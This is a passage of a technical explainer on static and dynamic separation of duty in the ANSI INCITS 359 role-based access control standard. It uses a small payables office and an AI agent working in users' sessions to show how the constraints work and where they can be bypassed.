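# Static and dynamic separation of duty in the ANSI INCITS 359 RBAC standard, applied to AI agent sessions

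## What separation of duty is for, and how the standard describes access

Separation of duty is a principle of internal control in which an organisation splits a sensitive task into steps and gives them to different people, so that nobody can carry out the whole task alone. Role-based access control (RBAC) is a way of managing who may do what on a computer system. An administrator attaches permissions to job functions, or roles, and assigns people to those roles, instead of granting each permission to each person. ANSI INCITS 359 is the American standard for RBAC. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approved it, and the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) publishes it. A system that follows the standard in full applies separation of duty both when an administrator assigns a role to a user and when the user activates that role.

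Both checks date from a time when users were people. Organisations now give some of the same work to AI agents, which may run for days, start other agents and act for several people at once. Whether the checks still restrain anything in these cases depends on their original purpose.

### One fraud, with one person and with two

Suppose two people, Dana and Omar, share the four roles in a small payables office, the part of a company that pays its suppliers.

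| Role | What it allows | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor Editor | Add a supplier to the vendor file, or change a supplier's bank details | Dana |
| Invoice Clerk | Enter a supplier's invoice for payment | Omar |
| Payment Approver | Release the payment of an invoice already entered | Omar |
| Bank Reconciler | Match the bank statement against the office's own records | Dana |

Suppose first that Dana works alone and holds all four roles. She sets up a company that exists only on paper and adds it to the vendor file with a bank account she controls. She enters an invoice for $4,800 of cleaning that nobody did, then approves the payment. When she matches the withdrawal to the invoice at the end of the month, all the records agree because she wrote them all.

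With the roles divided as in the table, the scheme stalls. Dana can still add the shell company, but she can neither enter its invoice nor approve it. Omar can do both, but only for suppliers in a vendor file that he cannot edit, and Dana sees the money leave when she reconciles the account. To steal the $4,800 in this way, knowingly and together, they would have to agree on it. (Omar's two roles still sit uneasily side by side. The check at activation exists for pairs like that.)

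ANSI's *Information Technology – Role Based Access Control* (2004) gives the purpose of separation of duty in clause 5.3 as making fraud and major errors impossible "without deliberate collusion of multiple users". (Clause numbers here follow the 2004 text, which is openly readable online.) Under the same clause, the organisation should make collusion less likely by giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests, so two user accounts are not enough if both serve the same interest.

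Three years earlier, Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues had described a more modest aim in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (2001), which was to reduce the risk of fraud by giving no individual enough authority to commit it alone. This version is easier to defend because fraud can succeed without collusion. Dana could post her shell company's invoice to the office as any other supplier would, and Omar, in a hurry, might enter and approve it in good faith. Two tired people can also miss an honest mistake, such as a wrong digit in an amount. Separation of duty ensures that a second person has to act, but it can't ensure that they check what they are handling.

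The fraud in the example is a common kind. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Billing schemes, which include shell-company invoices, figured in 21% of them, with a median loss of $90,000 and a median of 14 months before detection. ACFE also lists control issues or unwillingness to share duties as a warning sign, which 12% of perpetrators showed.

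A single perpetrator was behind 51% of the cases, the kind that separation of duty is meant to prevent. Two people were behind 18%, and three or more behind 31%. The median loss was $55,000 for one perpetrator, $125,000 for two and $324,000 for three or more. ACFE suggests that this is probably in part because people who work together can get round controls more easily. So the frauds that remain possible under separation of duty may well be the expensive ones. The figures cannot show how much theft the principle prevents, because each examiner described the largest case he or she had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and frauds that were prevented left no case to investigate.

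Employees also collude with people outside the company. The median loss was $240,000 when a vendor took part and $200,000 when other employees did. A vendor has no account in the payables system, so no rule about Dana's and Omar's roles will restrict it.

### Users, roles and permissions

ANSI INCITS 359 describes access with a few sets, so that a computer can check the principle. USERS contains the users, whom clause 4 limits to human beings, and ROLES contains the roles. OPS contains operations, such as reading a record or adding one, and OBS contains the objects the system protects, such as files, database tables or printers. A permission is an approval to perform an operation on one or more of those objects, and PRMS is the set of all permissions.

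Two relations tie the sets together. The first is user assignment:

UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES

In words, UA is a list of pairs, each naming one user and one role. The table above, written this way, becomes:

UA = {(Dana, Vendor Editor), (Dana, Bank Reconciler), (Omar, Invoice Clerk), (Omar, Payment Approver)}

Permission assignment does the same for permissions and roles:

PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES

Both relations are many-to-many. A user may hold several roles and a role may have several users, and the same is true of roles and permissions. No relation links a user directly to a permission, which is the main point of the design. If Omar moves to another department, the administrator deletes two pairs from UA instead of searching the vendor file, the ledger and the bank interface for his permissions. Separation rules are also shorter, because a rule about four roles can replace a rule about hundreds of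 individual permissions.

The notation includes functions that read these lists. The function assigned_users(r) returns every user paired with role r in UA, so assigned_users(Payment Approver) is {Omar}. Similarly, assigned_permissions(r) returns the permissions paired with r in PA.

### Sessions

Assignment alone does not put a role to work. The user must also activate it, and activation happens within a session, a record that links one user to the roles that user has switched on. For a session s, session_users(s) returns its owner (one user, despite the plural name) and session_roles(s) returns the active role set. A user can activate only roles that he or she already holds:

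session_roles(s) ⊆ {r ∈ ROLES | (session_users(s), r) ∈ UA}

The permissions available in the session are those of the active roles put together:

avail_session_perms(s) = ⋃ assigned_permissions(r), taken over every r in session_roles(s)

Suppose Omar logs in to enter invoices and activates only the Invoice Clerk role. He is also assigned the Payment Approver role in UA, but he cannot release a payment in that session until he activates it. Core RBAC, the mandatory part of the standard, requires that a user be able to exercise several roles at once, so Omar can activate both unless an added constraint prevents it. He can also have more than one session.

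Whether sessions belong in the standard's compulsory core has been disputed. Li, Byun and Bertino, in *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, wanted to move them out because some enterprise products manage roles centrally and then write the resulting settings into other systems. Users log in to those other systems, so the central product never handles a session and fails to conform to the 2004 text. Three of the original proposers, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu (2007), replied in *RBAC Standard Rationale* that sessions distinguish RBAC from ordinary user groups. Without sessions, all of a user's roles are always active, which may give the user more power than the task needs. They added that a central product does meet the requirement in combination with the systems it manages.

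Li and colleagues have a fair point about products, and they proposed making sessions optional, not abolishing them. But the reply matters more for separation of duty, because a limit on which roles may be active together is meaningless in a system where all roles are always active.

### Role hierarchies and the four components

Many organisations rank their roles. A role hierarchy, RH in the notation, is an ordering in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. The expression r₁ ≽ r₂ means that r₁ is senior to r₂ (or is the same role). Li and colleagues give the example of a hospital where Cardiologist and Dermatologist both stand above Doctor: whatever a doctor may do, a cardiologist may do as well. Membership runs the other way, so that everyone assigned to Cardiologist also counts as a user of Doctor. The standard therefore has a second, wider function for membership:

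authorized_users(r) = {u ∈ USERS | r′ ≽ r, (u, r′) ∈ UA}

This returns the users assigned to r or to any role senior to it. A check for conflicts of duty must cover both groups, because a user can acquire a role through the hierarchy without being paired with it in UA.

A general hierarchy allows a role to inherit from several others, while a limited hierarchy allows each role only one immediate junior. Li and colleagues found that the 2004 text mistakenly reverses the ordering sign in its formula for a role's inherited permissions. Implementing the formula as written would give every doctor the cardiologist's permissions. The payables office has four roles and no hierarchy.

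ANSI INCITS 359 has four components. Core RBAC covers users, roles, permissions, assignments and sessions. Hierarchical RBAC adds the ranking of roles. Static separation of duty (SSD) limits how many roles from a named set one user may hold, and dynamic separation of duty (DSD) limits how many roles from a named set may be active together in one session. Clause 5 defines the components as sets and relations. Clause 6 specifies the functions a system must provide for each component, such as AssignUser, which adds a user-role pair to UA.

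The two separation components are rules that count roles, which makes them narrower than the research of the time. Other researchers had already studied static constraints on users, operations and objects as well. Ferraiolo and colleagues left those out because they admitted a feature only if it was well understood in the literature and had at least one commercial or reference implementation. They knew of no commercial product with the more advanced static constraints.

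### Editions of the standard

David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formalised RBAC in 1992, and vendors began to build products on their model two years later. The vendors had not agreed on what the features of RBAC were, so NIST set out to supply a common definition. By 2010, most users in enterprises of 500 people or more were working under RBAC, according to an analysis by the research institute RTI International that NIST cites.

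Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (2000) wrote the first draft and presented it at a workshop in Berlin that July. It had four levels: flat, hierarchical, constrained and symmetric RBAC. The levels were cumulative, so a product that aimed at the constrained level, which included separation of duty, had to support hierarchies first. The paper also sketched a looser arrangement. The 2001 version replaced the levels with the four components, so the payables office can have both separation checks without defining a role hierarchy.

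That second version went to INCITS on 15 October 2001. A public review followed at the end of the year, and after some editorial and substantive changes ANSI approved the standard on 3 February 2004, going by the title page. (NIST dates the adoption to 11 February.)

An INCITS task group revised the text, and the new edition appeared on 29 May 2012. ANSI's rules call for standards to be periodically reaffirmed, revised or withdrawn. INCITS's 2017 listing records this standard as reaffirmed, and it was reaffirmed again in 2022. The ANSI store lists INCITS's *Information technology – Role Based Access Control* (2012) as the most recent edition, with the current designation INCITS 359-2012 (R2022) and no amendments or corrections.

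The 2012 edition keeps the division into a reference model and a functional specification. ANSI's *Role Based Access Control (RBAC), INCITS 359* reproduces its definition of a role, which matches the 2004 wording. One known difference is that, according to ANSI's scope statement, the 2012 edition covers only constraints that the RBAC system can evaluate from its own records. These constraints concern separation of duty and cardinality (the number of roles at which a combination becomes a violation). A companion standard, RBAC Policy-Enhanced, covers external conditions that may change in real time. The payables office would need something like the companion standard if it wanted to block approvals whenever its bank raised a fraud alert.

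### The agent that joins the office

Dana and Omar will soon work with an agent, which is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool call is a single request to a program or service that reads or changes something. For example, one call fetches an invoice from the mailbox, and another enters it in the ledger. A run is one execution of the agent on a task, from start to finish, including pauses. An agent may also start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its task.

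On Monday, Omar asks the agent to clear a backlog of 300 invoices. It enters most of them that day, then waits until Wednesday for a supplier to answer a query. While it waits, it starts a sub-agent to match last month's bank lines against the ledger. On Thursday, Dana asks the agent to correct a supplier's bank details, and Omar asks it to release the payments that are due. By Friday, a single run has done work from all four roles.

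## Static separation of duty: the check when a role is assigned

Static separation of duty (SSD) is a condition on the user-to-role assignment relation (UA), so the system checks it when an administrator assigns a role. The check does not depend on what the user is doing at the time or whether they are logged in.

### The constraint and its formula

ANSI's *Role Based Access Control* (2004) writes each constraint as a pair (rs, n) in clause 5.3.1. Here rs is a set of roles, and n, the cardinality, is a whole number no smaller than 2 and no larger than the number of roles in rs. SSD is the collection of all such pairs, and a system can have many of them. They all have to satisfy one formula:

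∀(rs, n) ∈ SSD, ∀t ⊆ rs: |t| ≥ n ⇒ ⋂ assigned_users(r) = ∅, taken over every r in t

The formula means that, for every constraint, no user may hold all the roles in any group t from the constraint's set if t has n or more roles. The symbol ⋂ stands for the users who appear on the membership list of every role in t, and ∅ is the empty set, so the last part means that there are no such users.

Li and colleagues, in their critique of the standard, give an equivalent version that is easier to program:

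|assigned_roles(u) ∩ rs| < n, for every user u

That is, count the roles from the set that a user holds, and the answer must be less than n.

Earlier RBAC models covered only pairs of roles that exclude each other. ANSI considered this too restrictive and allowed larger sets and larger values of n. Its example is a company in which nobody may hold three of the four roles in the purchasing function.

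### Choosing n for the payables office

The payables office also has four roles, so a user could hold any of 16 combinations. One is empty, four contain a single role, six contain two, four contain three, and one contains all four. With all four roles in the set and n = 3, the constraint forbids the five combinations of three or more roles. With n = 2, it also forbids the six pairs, for a total of 11.

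With n = 3, two people can run the office. Dana and Omar each keep their two current roles, and neither can carry out the shell-company theft alone, because it takes three roles. But n = 3 also allows any pair of roles, and some pairs are risky. Someone with both Vendor Editor and Payment Approver could put their own account number on a real supplier's record, then release the payment for a genuine invoice that a colleague had entered.

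Setting n = 2 stops anyone from holding that pair of roles or any other pair in the set, so a thief always needs somebody else to act. It also requires four people, one for each role, so Dana and Omar would have to leave two of the roles empty. For a large company, it is probably the better choice.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, distinguishes the objective (the minimum number of people a task must require) from the mechanism (the limit on roles). Because a user can hold at most n − 1 roles from the set, filling m roles takes at least m/(n − 1) people, rounded up. The paper proves that some objectives have an exact constraint, meaning one that forbids no staffing arrangement the objective would allow. The exact constraint is n = 2 when the task must require as many people as there are roles, and n equal to the number of roles when it must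 require only two.

No exact constraint exists between those extremes. Suppose the office wants at least three people to fill its four roles. It can set n = 2 for any three of the roles, but the fourth is then unrestricted. If the fourth is Bank Reconciler, the Payment Approver may hold it too and check their own payments against the bank statement.

An office can also combine several constraints. The table compares some of the possibilities.

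| Constraint | Combinations forbidden, out of 16 | Fewest people who can fill all four roles |
|---|---|---|
| All four roles, n = 4 | 1 | 2 |
| All four roles, n = 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Two pairs, each with n = 2: Vendor Editor and Payment Approver; Invoice Clerk and Bank Reconciler | 7 | 2 |
| Vendor Editor, Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver, n = 2 | 8 | 3 |
| All four roles, n = 2 | 11 | 4 |

The first row is too weak for this office. It only prevents Dana from holding all four roles, as she did originally, so she could still hold the three needed for the theft.

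Together, the two pairwise constraints forbid every combination that n = 3 forbids, because any three of the four roles include one of the forbidden pairs. They also forbid the dangerous pair of Vendor Editor and Payment Approver. Dana and Omar can both keep their present roles. This matters because some products define mutually exclusive roles in pairs. For instance, Sybase's database manual describes making two roles mutually exclusive for membership, so that no user can have both "payment_requestor" and "payment_approver".

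### The functions that enforce the constraint

Clause 6.3.1.1 turns the formula into conditions on administrative functions. Suppose that the office chooses n = 3 for all four roles. The administrator calls:

CreateSsdSet(Payables, {Vendor Editor, Invoice Clerk, Payment Approver, Bank Reconciler}, 3)

The system checks that no other constraint has the name Payables, that all four roles exist, that n is within its limits, and that current assignments satisfy the new constraint. Dana and Omar have two roles each, so the call succeeds.

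In core RBAC, AssignUser requires only that the user and the role exist and that the user does not already hold the role. Static separation of duty (SSD) also requires that every SSD constraint be satisfied after the assignment.

A new colleague, Priya, joins the office, and the administrator calls AssignUser(Priya, Vendor Editor). She would have one role from the set, so the system accepts the call and adds the pair to UA. The administrator then calls AssignUser(Omar, Vendor Editor) to cover for Dana's holiday. To test this, the system looks at each group of three roles from the set. (It need not look at all four together, since anyone who held all four would also hold three.) For one of the groups, the membership lists after the assignment would be:

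- Vendor Editor: Dana, Priya, Omar
- Invoice Clerk: Omar
- Payment Approver: Omar

Omar appears on all three lists, so their intersection is {Omar} instead of the empty set. The system therefore refuses the call and leaves UA unchanged.

Two other functions can tighten an existing constraint. SetSsdSetCardinality changes n, and AddSsdRoleMember adds a role to the set without changing n. Both have the same final condition as CreateSsdSet. The call SetSsdSetCardinality(Payables, 2) fails because Dana and Omar hold two roles each. Likewise, AddSsdRoleMember could not add Invoice Clerk to a separate constraint on Vendor Editor and Payment Approver with n = 2 while Omar holds both Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver.

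The system rejects a stricter rule if existing assignments already break it, even though that is when an office most needs one. The formula has to hold for all of UA at every moment, including assignments made years ago, so if the system recorded a constraint that Dana already violated, the formula would be false from the start. The test in AssignUser also covers every user's assignments, so Dana's old violation would make it fail for everybody, and the administrator couldn't even give Priya her first role.

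The system also cannot determine which role Dana should lose, so the administrator has to choose the role, remove it with DeassignUser, and then create the constraint. An office introducing SSD should expect some refusals at first and can use them to identify its existing conflicts.

Loosening a constraint is easier. Raising n can't create a violation, and DeleteSsdSet requires only that the constraint exists. None of these functions checks who is calling it. Anyone who can call both DeleteSsdSet and AssignUser can remove the limit and then assign whatever roles they like, so the office should not give access to these functions to the people and agents whose roles the constraints restrict.

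### Why a hierarchy changes the count

The office has had no role hierarchy so far. Suppose it now creates a Payables Manager role, senior to Vendor Editor, Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver, and wants to give it to Ruth. She would inherit the permissions of all three junior roles and could steal the $4,800 by herself. But her only entry in UA would be for Payables Manager, which isn't in the Payables set, so her count based on assigned users would be zero.

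For systems with a hierarchy, clause 5.3.1 therefore puts authorized_users in place of assigned_users and leaves the rest of the formula as it was:

∀(rs, n) ∈ SSD, ∀t ⊆ rs: |t| ≥ n ⇒ ⋂ authorized_users(r) = ∅, taken over every r in t

Through her senior role, Ruth now counts as a member of three roles in the set, which is a violation when n = 3. Ferraiolo and colleagues described this effect as a conflict that passes up the hierarchy. If Billing Clerk excludes Accounts Receivable Clerk, it also excludes Accounts Receivable Supervisor, which inherits the clerk role.

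A change in the hierarchy can now break a constraint even if no one receives a new role. AddInheritance, the function that places one role above another, therefore gets an SSD condition of its own. Suppose Ruth already holds Payables Manager when the administrator starts to build the hierarchy:

1. AddInheritance(Payables Manager, Vendor Editor) succeeds, and Ruth's count is one.
2. AddInheritance(Payables Manager, Invoice Clerk) succeeds, and her count is two.
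3. AddInheritance(Payables Manager, Payment Approver) fails, because her count would be three.

If the administrator builds the hierarchy before anyone holds the role, all three calls succeed, and the system should instead refuse the later call AssignUser(Ruth, Payables Manager). In the 2004 text, the written conditions in clause 6.3.2.1 require every SSD constraint to hold after the assignment, which rules Ruth out. But the formal definition below them adds the new user only to the list of the role named in the call. Payables Manager is not in the constrained set, so Ruth is not added to any of the lists being tested, and the call succeeds. The formal definition of AddInheritance has a similar gap, since it adds the senior role's users to the junior role named in the call but not to roles further down. A programmer should follow the written conditions and recalculate the authorized users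 before testing the constraints.

Anyone evaluating an existing product can test this case in a few minutes by creating an empty senior role above three conflicting ones, assigning a test user to it, and checking whether the system rejects the assignment.

Kuhn, in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (1997), proved a stricter result for his own model, in which two mutually exclusive roles can never have a common senior. An organisation that uses exclusion therefore can't have a "root" role that inherits everything. Under the standard's formula such a role may exist, but nobody can hold it if it inherits n or more roles from one set. The standard does add a restriction in Annex A, which is binding: roles on the same chain of inheritance cannot belong to the same SSD set. (Inherited roles cause a different difficulty at activation, where the system counts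 only the roles in the session.)

### Permissions can move while the roles stay put

The check counts roles, but a user makes payments through permissions. Clause 6.1.1 requires only that the permission be valid and the role exist for GrantPermission to give a role a new permission. Clause 6.3.1.1 redefines AssignUser and leaves the other core functions unchanged, so GrantPermission never tests an SSD constraint.

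Suppose Omar is away and invoices are piling up. The system has refused to give Dana his roles, so the administrator instead grants the Vendor Editor role permission to enter invoices and release payments. Both calls succeed. Dana still has two roles, below the limit of three, and every SSD constraint is satisfied. She can now add a shell company, enter its invoice and pay it. Even n = 2 would not prevent this, since she needs only the Vendor Editor role.

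Li, Tripunitara and Bizri warn against treating the constraint as if it were the policy, because a constraint that was adequate when the administrator wrote it can become inadequate when a role's permissions change. If all the permissions for a task end up in one role, limiting how many roles a user may hold cannot restore the separation. They conclude that someone must recheck the constraints against the policy whenever a role gains a permission that the policy covers or the role hierarchy gains a link.

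Kuhn's paper explains what an administrator has to control. He starts from a safety condition, which is that no user may have all the permissions needed for a sensitive task, and then asks how far roles may share permissions before exclusion stops guaranteeing it. Two of his answers matter most:

- Under complete exclusion, a permission that belongs to a mutually exclusive role belongs to no other role in the system.
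- Under partial exclusion, two mutually exclusive roles may share permissions with each other and with outside roles, provided each has at least one permission that the other lacks.

Kuhn proved that complete exclusion, enforced at assignment, is enough to meet the safety condition, as long as the task's permissions are split between mutually exclusive roles. Partial exclusion is necessary but not enough. In his example, roles P and Q are exclusive, and Q has permissions b and c. If role R also has b and role S also has c, a user with P can take R and S and get all of Q's permissions.

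The same thing can happen in the payables office even if no one changes the original four roles. Over the years, the office might create a Month-End Helper role that can enter invoices and a Holiday Cover role that can release payments. Because neither belongs to the Payables set, Dana could hold both along with her own two roles, and the system would still count only two roles from that set.

His proof covers pairs of exclusive roles, where n = 2. The same reasoning works for larger values if the task's permissions are spread over at least n roles in the set and no other role has them. A user who can hold only n − 1 of those roles must then lack at least one permission. Setting n = 3 therefore prevents one user from committing the shell-company theft, which needs permissions from three different roles. One user could still redirect a real supplier's payment, which needs permissions from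 only two, so those two roles need their own constraint.

Taken literally, complete exclusion would forbid the Invoice Clerk and the Payment Approver from sharing any permission, but both have to view invoices. Kuhn suggests giving each permission that needs separating to a unique role, which other roles can then inherit, and notes that exclusive roles may have a common junior role. So the office could put viewing invoices in a basic Payables Staff role that everyone inherits, and keep adding suppliers, entering invoices, releasing payments and reconciling accounts in one role each. The standard doesn't require any of this, so an administrator has to add the rule, for example by having the system refuse any GrantPermission call that would give one of those four permissions to a second role.

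The administrator can check whether the separation has already failed by listing the permissions each user's roles grant and looking for anyone who could complete the whole task. The standard defines a function that lists these permissions, UserPermissions, but makes it optional. AssignedRoles is mandatory, but it would return only Dana's two roles, not their permissions.

### What holds during a session, and what can slip through over time

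Under SSD, clause 6.3.1.2 keeps the core versions of the session functions CreateSession, AddActiveRole, DropActiveRole and CheckAccess. These functions don't need an SSD test, because a session can activate only roles that its owner already holds or inherits. If SSD prevents Omar from being a Vendor Editor, he can't activate that role in any session, no matter how many he opens or how long they last.

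This makes the static check attractive for long-running work. If the agent operates only in Omar's sessions, it can't use the Vendor Editor role, however often it pauses or restarts. But the guarantee covers one user at a time, so its strength depends on whether an agent's roles are counted together with its owner's.

Static separation of duty also covers only one moment at a time. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri give the example of Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order goods, and then receives permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once. In the payables office, Dana could add her shell company on Monday and swap roles with Omar on Tuesday. Her new roles, Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver, would let her enter and pay the company's invoice. The role assignments satisfy the formula on both days. To prevent this,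 the office could clear all unfinished work that involves a permission before taking that permission away from someone. Alternatively, it could record who did each step and check the record before the next step.

When an administrator removes a role with DeassignUser during such a swap, the role may still be active in an open session. The standard leaves it to the implementation whether to end that session, switch off the role, or let the session run to its normal end. With the last option, Dana could receive Omar's two roles on Tuesday while an agent working in her Monday session still had Vendor Editor active. AssignUser would allow this because it checks UA, not open sessions. An office whose sessions last for days should choose a system that switches the role off at once, or close the user's sessions before it reassigns the roles.

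## Dynamic separation of duty: the check when a role is activated

Since the swap, Dana has been both an Invoice Clerk and a Payment Approver. The static constraint allows this because n = 3, which lets her hold any two of the four payables roles. But with both roles active, she could enter an invoice and release the money for it. Dynamic separation of duty (DSD) lets her keep both roles but stops her from having them active together in one session.

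### The cashier who is also a supervisor

ANSI explains the idea in clause 5.3.2 with two roles, Cashier and Cashier Supervisor. The supervisor may acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer, and one employee may hold both roles. If she tries to switch from cashier to supervisor, the system requires her to drop the Cashier role first, which forces her to close the drawer. ANSI concludes that no conflict of interest will arise as long as no one can take on both roles at the same time.

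Much of the protection here comes from closing the cash drawer. The supervisor's power applies to an open drawer, and the employee's drawer is shut by the time she becomes a supervisor. Under the standard, dropping a role only removes it from the session, so the software that runs the till has to close the drawer. An office with nothing comparable to the drawer will get less protection from the same rule.

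### The constraint and its formula

A DSD constraint is a pair (rs, n) with the same limits on n as a static one, and DSD is the collection of these pairs. Slightly condensed, the formula is:

∀s ∈ SESSIONS, ∀(rs, n) ∈ DSD, ∀t ⊆ rs: t ⊆ session_roles(s) ⇒ |t| < n

That is, if every role in some group t from the constraint's set is active in the same session, the group must have fewer than n roles. Li and colleagues again give a shorter equivalent in their critique of the standard:

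|session_roles(s) ∩ rs| < n, for every session s

This dynamic constraint counts the roles active in each session and does not refer to users, whereas their short form of the static constraint counts the roles each user holds.

The administrator sets up the constraint for the payables office with one call:

CreateDsdSet(Enter and Pay, {Invoice Clerk, Payment Approver}, 2)

The conditions match those of CreateSsdSet, except that the system tests open sessions instead of assignments, so it does not matter that Dana holds both roles. A DSD constraint with the same roles and the same n as a static one would add little, because nobody could hold enough of the roles to break it. DSD is useful for combinations of roles that an organisation is willing to let one person hold.

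### Dana's session, call by call

Four functions control roles and access during a session. CreateSession opens a session for a user with an initial active role set. AddActiveRole activates another role, and DropActiveRole deactivates one. CheckAccess takes a session, an operation and an object, and returns true or false.

In core RBAC, CreateSession requires that the user exist and hold every role in the initial set. AddActiveRole requires that the user hold the new role and own the session. Under DSD, both also require that the resulting active role set satisfy every DSD constraint.

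On Wednesday morning Dana logs in. The table follows her session, s1.

| Step | Call | Result | Active role set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CreateSession(Dana, {Invoice Clerk, Payment Approver}, s1) | Refused | None, as no session exists |
| 2 | CreateSession(Dana, {Invoice Clerk}, s1) | Succeeds | {Invoice Clerk} |
| 3 | CheckAccess(s1, enter, invoices) | True | {Invoice Clerk} |
| 4 | AddActiveRole(Dana, s1, Payment Approver) | Refused | {Invoice Clerk} |
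| 5 | CheckAccess(s1, release, payments) | False | {Invoice Clerk} |
| 6 | DropActiveRole(Dana, s1, Invoice Clerk) | Succeeds | ∅ |
| 7 | AddActiveRole(Dana, s1, Payment Approver) | Succeeds | {Payment Approver} |
| 8 | CheckAccess(s1, release, payments) | True | {Payment Approver} |
| 9 | CheckAccess(s1, enter, invoices) | False | {Payment Approver} |

The refusal at step 1 can surprise an office that has just turned on DSD. Under Annex A, CreateSession gives the user a default set of active roles, which must not violate any DSD constraint. Some products may activate every role a user holds at login, and these need a smaller default set for Dana, or she cannot log in.

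At step 4, the system counts how many roles from the constrained set would be active if Payment Approver were added. The count would be two, but it must be less than two, so the system refuses the activation. The session continues unchanged, with Invoice Clerk still active.

After step 6, Dana has a session with no roles. The standard permits this, but she can't do anything in the session until she activates a role.

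### What CheckAccess tests

The answer at step 5 is false, but the DSD constraint is not the direct reason. CheckAccess has a short definition:

result = true if some r ∈ session_roles(s) has ((operation, object), r) ∈ PA

So the result is true if at least one active role carries the permission, and false otherwise. At step 5, the result is false because Invoice Clerk is the only active role and it does not carry the permission to release payments. With the same active roles, the result would be the same in a system with no DSD constraints. The constraint affects the result only by keeping Payment Approver out of the session at step 4.

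Clause 6.4.1.2 redefines CreateSession and AddActiveRole for DSD and leaves the other core session functions unchanged. Clause 6.4.2.2 does the same for systems with a role hierarchy. Annex A.4.1 states that DSD constraints are "enforced only at the time of role activation within a user session".

Testing at activation is enough to keep the formula true, because the number of active roles can rise only when someone opens a session or activates a role. Dana could release 300 payments after step 7, and the system would not need to count the active roles again. GrantPermission can defeat a DSD constraint just as it can a static one, even in the middle of a session. If the administrator used it to let Invoice Clerks release payments, repeating step 5 would return true.

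The 2012 edition may differ here by testing constraints at every request. ANSI's scope statement for that edition describes the evaluation of constraints as part of the access control decision, but it also lists the enforcement of constraints on role activation separately from the calculation of an access decision, as the 2004 text does. The statement therefore doesn't establish that CheckAccess changed, and anyone certifying a product against the 2012 edition should read that function's definition there.

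### Two windows

Clause 5.3.2 introduces DSD as a limit on the roles that a user can activate "within or across a user's sessions", and Annex B.4 repeats the phrase. Under that wording, the system would count Dana's active roles across all her sessions. But the formula in the same clause applies to each session separately, and the sentence introducing it mentions only "a user's session", in the singular. The description of CreateDsdSet in clause 6.4.1.1 is even clearer, prohibiting roles from being active together "in the same session".

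Suppose that Dana has reached step 2 and has Invoice Clerk active in s1. Instead of dropping it, she opens a second window:

CreateSession(Dana, {Payment Approver}, s2)

The DSD condition applies only to the new session's initial role set. That set has one role from the constraint, so the call succeeds. Dana can now enter an invoice in one window and release its payment in the other without dropping either role.

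Clause 5.1 defines the permissions available to a user as those of the roles active across all of the user's sessions. By that definition, Dana has both sets of permissions at once, which DSD was supposed to prevent.

Researchers have interpreted the standard in two ways. In *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, Chadwick, Xu and colleagues interpret DSD as limiting the roles that a user activates at the same time in one or more sessions, while Li, Tripunitara and Bizri interpret it as limiting only the roles activated within a single session.

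*The RSL99 Language for Role-Based Separation of Duty Constraints* (Ahn and Sandhu, 1999) had already defined two forms of DSD when ANSI approved the standard. The user-based form counts roles across all of a user's sessions, and the session-based form counts them within each session separately. The standard's formula is the session-based form. Sandhu also co-wrote the 2001 proposal, so the proposers almost certainly knew about both forms.

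The narrower reading is safer to rely on. Clause 2 ties conformance to the functional specifications in clause 6, where all the DSD tests concern one session at a time. A product can therefore pass them all and still let Dana work in two windows. A vendor can also count across sessions, but a buyer should not assume this from a phrase in the introduction.

### One role after the other

Dana can carry out the theft with the steps in the table, without a second window. On Monday, when she was still a Vendor Editor, she added her shell company to the vendor file. On Wednesday she enters its $4,800 invoice after step 3, drops Invoice Clerk at step 6, activates Payment Approver at step 7 and releases the payment after step 8. Every successful call is valid, and the two roles are never active together. Omar now reconciles the bank account, but he will find an invoice that matches the payment.

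Li, Tripunitara and Bizri use cases like this to argue that DSD does not enforce separation of duty at all. Each session belongs to one user, so a task that needs two people has to be spread over several sessions. A constraint that applies within one session cannot stop one person from owning all of them. In their example, a user opens a session, does the first half of a sensitive task in one role, ends the session, and opens another to finish the task in the conflicting role. Dana's version is quicker because she never logs out.

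Their argument is hard to rebut using the standard itself. Under static separation of duty, n determines the minimum number of people needed to fill a set of roles, whereas under DSD the minimum is always one. Even with all four payables roles in the set and n = 2, someone who held all four could run the office alone by activating them one at a time.

Yet DSD does seem to work in the cashier example, because the supervisor can act on an open drawer and the drawer closes when the employee stops being a cashier. Dana's invoice, however, stays in the ledger when she stops being a clerk, and the approver can act on any invoice there. So before relying on DSD for a pair of roles, an administrator should check whether a user can still act on work done in one role after switching to the other, which is nearly always possible in an office that handles documents.

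DSD also cannot distinguish one piece of work from another. Separation of duty is meant to stop Dana from approving an invoice she entered herself, not from entering one invoice and approving another that Omar entered. The DSD formula doesn't refer to individual invoices, so the system treats the two cases alike. It blocks both if she wants the two roles active at once but allows both if she activates them one at a time.

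Chadwick and colleagues describe a tax office with the same difficulty. A clerk prepares a refund cheque, two different managers approve or reject it, a third manager collects their decisions, and a second clerk issues or voids the cheque. The process requires five people but only two roles, Clerk and Manager. A clerk who prepares a cheque and later issues it has activated only the Clerk role, so no DSD constraint between the two roles can stop them. The rule that different clerks must prepare and issue a cheque also applies to each refund separately, so a clerk may prepare one cheque and issue another.

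According to the paper, the standard could deal with this only if the tax office artificially defined a separate role for each task. Even then, DSD alone wouldn't be enough, because a clerk who held both the preparing and issuing roles could switch between them, as Dana does.

Constraints based on action history address this problem. One example is the record of who did each step, which guards against role swaps. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a paper on the authority of AI agents, traces history-based constraints to research from 1988.

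### A senior role that carries both duties

Ruth still has no Payables Manager role, because it would have given her three roles from the static constraint. The administrator now removes Vendor Editor from its inheritance, so that Payables Manager is senior only to Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver. Ruth's static count would be two, and the system accepts the assignment. She logs in:

CreateSession(Ruth, {Payables Manager}, s3)

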